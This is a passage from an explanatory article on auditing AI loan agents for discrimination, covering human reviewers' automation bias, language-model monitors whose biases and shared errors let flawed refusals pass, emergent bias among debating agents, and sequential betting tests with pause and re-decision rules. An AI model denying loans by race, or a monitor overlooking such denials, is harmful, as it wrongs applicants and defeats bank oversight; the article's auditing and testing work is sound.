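Many biases are also too small to notice in one case. Morla and colleagues found a consistent difference between groups in four hiring results, but it was only 0.16 to 0.31 of the standard deviation between repeated runs. A reviewer looking at a single file cannot tell whether a score is one or two points low because of bias or because of ordinary variation between runs.

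A bank might try to fix this by having the monitor rerun each refusal once under a white name. Suppose the name causes the whole gap, and every file has the same chance of approval under a given name. The rerun would then approve 60% of the refused Black applicants, but a rerun under their own names would approve 45%. One changed answer is therefore very weak evidence about one applicant. A hundred runs under each name could show whether the name affects the decision on that file, as they did for applicant A, but the bank would then be running a controlled experiment.

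A single case can also suggest discrimination where there is none. Suppose the agent approves applicants with excellent credit 98% of the time, whatever their race. A reviewer finds that it refused a Black applicant with a credit score of 760 and a debt ratio of 30%, which looks like clear discrimination. But when the auditor reruns the file 100 times under the applicant's own name and 100 times under white names, the agent approves it 98 and 97 times respectively. The refusal was a random error of a kind that also affects about one in 50 white applicants with excellent credit.

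The bank should still reverse the refusal. If a similar white applicant got a loan, examiners could also treat the case as an apparent violation. The bank's best evidence would then be the reruns and the approval rates for both groups.

### How well people review an agent's decisions

Experiments are discouraging for banks that expect a human reviewer to notice bias that the paperwork doesn't show. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a loan or a job, and earned more if the chosen applicant performed well. Some decided alone, while others had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality or from one that used both and strongly favoured men.

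The researchers told participants whether their AI was fair or discriminatory, and warned those with the discriminatory AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. This information made no difference to how closely participants followed the advice. They had somewhat favoured women when working alone. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, and participants favoured men with the discriminatory AI.

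They also often didn't follow the AI's advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Their own preferences about gender and nationality also affected their choices, with or without an AI, so some of their departures from the fair AI's advice reintroduced discrimination.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found that people followed biased advice much more closely. The researchers asked 528 people to pick three of five job candidates for interview. They had chosen work histories of similar quality, so there was usually no right answer. Without AI, or with AI that had no racial preference, people chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the AI favoured one group, people favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Some were swayed even when they thought the AI's recommendations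 were poor.

The two experiments differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the stronger effect is that Wilson and colleagues' candidates were so evenly matched. Marginal loan files are also closely balanced, and a reviewer with no strong reason to prefer either answer may simply accept the one the AI recommends. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the EU's AI Act explicitly mentions this tendency to over-rely on a machine.

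In the mortgage data that Bhutta and colleagues studied, lenders refused Black applicants 4.3 percentage points more often than white applicants with the same recommendation from a race-blind automated system. Controlling for credit risk reduced this difference but didn't eliminate it. Lenders were still more likely to refuse minority applicants than white applicants when the system had recommended approval, and more likely to approve white applicants when it hadn't, though unrecorded risks may explain part of this. Most of the overall gap didn't come from overrides, since lenders who followed the automated recommendations exactly would still have refused Black applicants about nine percentage points more often than white applicants.

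Overrides can widen the gap between groups even when each one helps an applicant. In the worked example, suppose reviewers overturn 13 of the 95 refusals: eight of the 40 for white applicants and five of the 55 for Black applicants. Thirteen more people get loans, but the gap grows from 15 points to 18.

The evidence on accuracy is more encouraging. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which some loan evaluators could see the main signals behind an algorithm's advice. They didn't disagree with the advice much more often than the other evaluators, but they chose better when to disagree. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a small-business lender and found that loan officers added more profit to an AI's recommendations when they gathered soft information, meaning knowledge about a borrower that is hard to put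 into numbers. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's.

Human review seems most useful when the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't. A reviewer who phones the applicant may well improve the decision, but one who reads the agent's memo and clicks "approve" probably won't. In either case, the bank should record overrides and compare them between groups, as it would the agent's decisions. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also recommends showing reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases, and giving them clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI.

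### Language models as reviewers

A second language model can read every file, which few banks could afford to have people do. But models are also biased when they evaluate text. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues had models compare pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4's verdicts were consistent only 65% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, and two weaker models nearly always chose an answer that the researchers had padded with repetition. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that models tended to rate their own writing above writing by people or other models, even when human readers saw no difference in quality.

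Those models are obsolete, and newer ones are probably better judges. A more lasting worry is that the agent and its monitor may make the same mistakes. In a 2025 study of many language models, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one large set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If the agent rates letters in imperfect English as less convincing, a monitor built on a similar model may judge the resulting refusals reasonable. Using a model from another company for the monitor should help, but it doesn't guarantee independent judgment.

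A bank can test the monitor much as it tests the agent. It can plant known errors in some files and count how many the monitor catches, including errors in long, well-written memos. It can also give the monitor the same memo under different applicant names, because the monitor's flags can delay applicants. If the monitor sends 10% of white applicants' approvals and 20% of Black applicants' approvals to an underwriter for another look, it delays Black applicants more often, even if the underwriter approves them all.

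### Disparities that arise between agents

Some banks will split the work between several agents, and a monitor on each agent can miss their combined effect. Suppose an intake agent marks 20% of white applicants' files and 50% of Black applicants' files as "needs a closer look", and each mark looks defensible on its own. A second agent approves 70% of unmarked files and 40% of marked ones, whatever the applicant's race. As a result, 64% of white applicants and 55% of Black applicants get loans.

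Agents that discuss a case can also produce a gap between groups that none of them produces alone. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) simulated this with ten language models in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*. In each system, three different models debated a case for up to five rounds, usually until all three agreed. Eight systems judged the credit risk of customers in German bank records, and twelve predicted whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000. They compared each system's gaps between men and women with those of its member models working alone.

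Debate usually helped a little. For credit risk, it reduced the gap in accuracy between men and women by a median of 8%. But in the worst 5% of comparisons, that gap grew by at least 45%. The gap in false positives, meaning good borrowers wrongly labelled as risky, more than tripled in the worst 5%.

The individual models' accuracy gaps didn't predict the gap when they worked together. In one income-prediction system, each of the three models was 10.8 to 11.5 points less accurate for one sex than for the other, and together their gap was more than 13 points. In another, three models with gaps of 9.5 to 10.9 points had a combined gap of 7.7 points under one style of debate.

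The most dramatic figures need some caution, because a gap that triples from half a point to a point and a half is still small, and with only eight credit systems the extremes rest on very few comparisons. The models are also old, and they classified short profiles instead of working through loan files. Still, the practical advice to test the whole system as well as its parts seems right. A bank that replaces one of three agents has a new system, even if the new agent did well in its own tests.

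### People who leave no file

Monitoring starts when there is a decision to check, so it misses everyone who gave up earlier. If two people ask about mortgages and the agent warmly invites one to apply but gives the other a list of obstacles, the second may never apply, leaving only the chat as a record.

Even good studies of lending decisions can miss unequal treatment that happens before a decision. Bhutta and colleagues left out applications that people withdrew or never completed, because lenders had made no decision on them. They cite research finding that minority applicants were more likely to complete a mortgage application when they had a minority loan officer, which suggests that help during the process matters. They looked separately for signs that lenders discouraged minorities from applying and found no clear evidence of it, though some earlier studies had found unequal treatment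 at that stage. Some people stay away without ever contacting a lender. In a 2019 survey that the paper cites, Black and Hispanic respondents were two to three times as likely as white respondents to fear being refused credit.

A bank can partly fill this gap by saving chats from people who don't apply and counting how many in each group drop out at each step. But the bank will often lack their names and addresses, so it can't estimate their race. Invented enquiries work better. The auditor sends the agent the same opening question under many names and compares how often the agent offers help, mentions obstacles or suggests applying. Neither method covers people who never contact the bank.

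### A workable programme

These limits suggest using per-case checks for the errors they can find, and testing for discrimination separately. For a bank with a few thousand applications a year, a reasonable schedule might be:

| Check | When | What calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, facts, forbidden reasons and notices | Every case, before the decision goes out | Any error |
| Running test on pairs of similar marginal applicants | After each new pair | The running total reaches its alarm level |
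| Gaps at each decision point, including overrides, monitors' flags and dropouts | Every quarter | A gap that survives correction for the number of tests |
| Reruns of the whole system with names and other signals changed | Before each model or prompt change | A gap above the bank's limit, or a result too uncertain to rule one out |
| A fixed set of test files | Every week | Answers that shift by more than their normal variation |

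The weekly check is meant to detect any model changes the vendor doesn't announce. The quarterly tests use the methods described earlier. The running test needs more explanation.

### Watching continuously without constant false alarms

A bank that waits for the quarterly test could refuse people unfairly for three months before noticing. Recalculating the gap every week and acting when it becomes significant could reveal the problem sooner, but it also increases the risk of a false alarm. Checking a growing set of data ten times at the 5% level raises that risk from 5% to about 19%, and further checks raise it more.

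Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that an auditor can check as often as they like. Imagine a sceptic who starts with $1 and bets that the agent favours white applicants. The auditor pairs each new marginal Black applicant with a similar white applicant, using only facts from before the agent acted, and the sceptic bets on each pair before seeing the results. After pair *t*, the sceptic's money is

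$$K_t=K_{t-1}\left[1+\lambda_t\,(Y_{t,c}-Y_{t,p})\right]$$

where $Y_{t,c}$ is 1 if the agent approved the white applicant and 0 if it didn't, $Y_{t,p}$ is the same for the Black applicant, and $\lambda_t$ is the share of the money at stake. With a stake of 25%, the sceptic's money grows by a quarter whenever only the white applicant gets the loan, and shrinks by a quarter whenever only the Black applicant does. If both get the same answer, nothing changes.

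If the agent approves both groups equally often, this is a fair game, and the sceptic's expected money stays at $1 however they bet. The chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, because if it were higher, the sceptic could stop at $20 and expect to end up with more than $1. An auditor who raises the alarm at $20 therefore has at most a 5% risk of a false alarm, even after checking every day for years.

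At the earlier approval rates of 60% and 45%, about 33 of 100 pairs would have only the white applicant approved and 18 only the Black applicant. The sceptic would then have $1.25^{33}\times 0.75^{18}\approx 8.9$ dollars, which isn't enough for an alarm, although a single planned test on the same data would have been significant. Monitoring needs stronger evidence than a single test because it allows the results to be checked at any time. If the gap persisted, the alarm would come after roughly 140 pairs on average.

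Chugg and colleagues adjust the stake as results come in, up to half the money. On credit, census and insurance data, they compared their test with the common practice of collecting a batch, testing it, and collecting more if the result isn't significant. That practice produced far too many false alarms. Correcting for the repeated tests reduced them, but the corrected tests usually took longer than the betting method to find real gaps.

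The bank should also watch for bias against white applicants. It can give a second sceptic $1 to bet the other way, and raise both alarm levels to $40 to keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5%. To ignore very small gaps, it can subtract a tolerance from each result. A three-point tolerance would delay the alarm in the example from about 140 pairs to more than 200. The tolerance only determines when the bank investigates, since the law doesn't permit even a small amount of disparate treatment.

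The test can handle changes to the model, but it is simpler to restart at $1 with each new version. With a fixed stake of 25%, the sceptic would typically have about four cents left after 200 pairs if the agent were fair and approved half of each group. If the next version were biased, the sceptic would have to win back those losses first. Each restart has its own 5% risk of a false alarm, so a bank with ten versions a year might see one about every two years.

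A low total doesn't show that the agent is fair. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) proposes a test that can find an agent either compliant or non-compliant. It compares how well the data fit a gap within the tolerance and a gap above it, and stops when one fits sufficiently better than the other. In the paper's experiments, the test often reached no verdict when the gap was close to the tolerance. The stopping thresholds also don't exactly guarantee the test's error rates, so a bank shouldn't treat a "compliant" result as proof of compliance.

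An alarm means only that similar applicants are getting different results. The auditor still needs reruns and a file review to find out why.

### Retesting after a change

Any change to the model, the prompt, the tools or the policy documents can invalidate an earlier test result. Bowen and colleagues removed a large approval gap by adding a few words to a prompt, and a few careless words could probably create one. A bank should run its controlled tests before a new version makes real decisions, and keep the old version available until the new one passes.

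Requiring the full set of tests after every corrected typo would be wasteful, and staff would soon find ways around the requirement. If the fixed test files show no change after a small edit, a short test on borderline files may be enough. A new model or any change to how agents pass work to each other always needs the full set.

### Pausing the agent and re-deciding cases

The bank should write its rules for pausing the agent before it needs them, because few people will want to stop a system that saves thousands of hours when the only evidence against it is a statistic. The rules should specify the alarm level, who can pause the agent, and who takes over its work. The person who can pause the agent shouldn't report to the manager whose targets depend on it.

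A pause can be partial. The bank could first stop the agent from refusing marginal applicants, so that it still approves loans and prepares files but an underwriter decides the rest. If reruns then confirm that names affect its answers, the bank should withdraw it from those decisions altogether. The underwriters may have biases too, so the bank has to keep testing outcomes during the pause.

The bank must then decide whom to help. Suppose the alarm in the example came after 140 pairs, when the agent had refused about 77 Black applicants and 56 white ones. At the white applicants' rate, it would have refused 21 fewer Black applicants, but the bank can't tell which 21. It should therefore decide all 133 refused applications again. Including the white applicants adds little work and avoids giving anyone a second chance because of race. The bank should leave existing approvals alone.

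The people who re-decide the files should work from the original application, without seeing the agent's answer, its memo or the applicant's name. They should ask for any document the agent should have requested. The bank also needs to contact people who withdrew after a request that the agent made unequally. A new decision will come too late for some applicants, because the house has been sold or they have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. The bank can pay the difference in interest, but it can't easily value the loss of a house.

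The review should go back to the day the faulty version went into use, even if the alarm came months later. If nobody knows which change caused the problem, the auditor can rerun the same files through each earlier version until the gap disappears.

### What remains unsettled

Discrimination is hardest to detect in very small groups. Detecting a gap between rates of 60% and 45% with reasonable reliability takes about 170 marginal applicants in each group. A bank that sees 12 marginal Native American applicants a year would need 14 years, and would have replaced its agent many times by then. Groups defined by several traits, such as older Hispanic women, quickly become too small as well. Reruns don't help show whether neutral rules disadvantage these groups, because the bank has seen so few of these applicants' real finances.

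Discrimination is hard to detect when it is based on characteristics that banks rarely record, such as religion or disability. Surname methods estimate neither well. An auditor can add a donation to a mosque or a payment for a wheelchair to a bank statement and see whether the agent's answer changes. This tests only the clues the auditor thought of, and it doesn't show the bank's real approval rates for Muslim or disabled applicants.

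Pooling data across banks could help with small groups. If 30 banks use the same model for similar loans, a regulator could combine their results and collect in a few months a sample that would take one bank years. A gap in the pooled data wouldn't show that every bank has the problem, because each has its own prompt and policy, but the regulator and the banks could use it to decide where to look.
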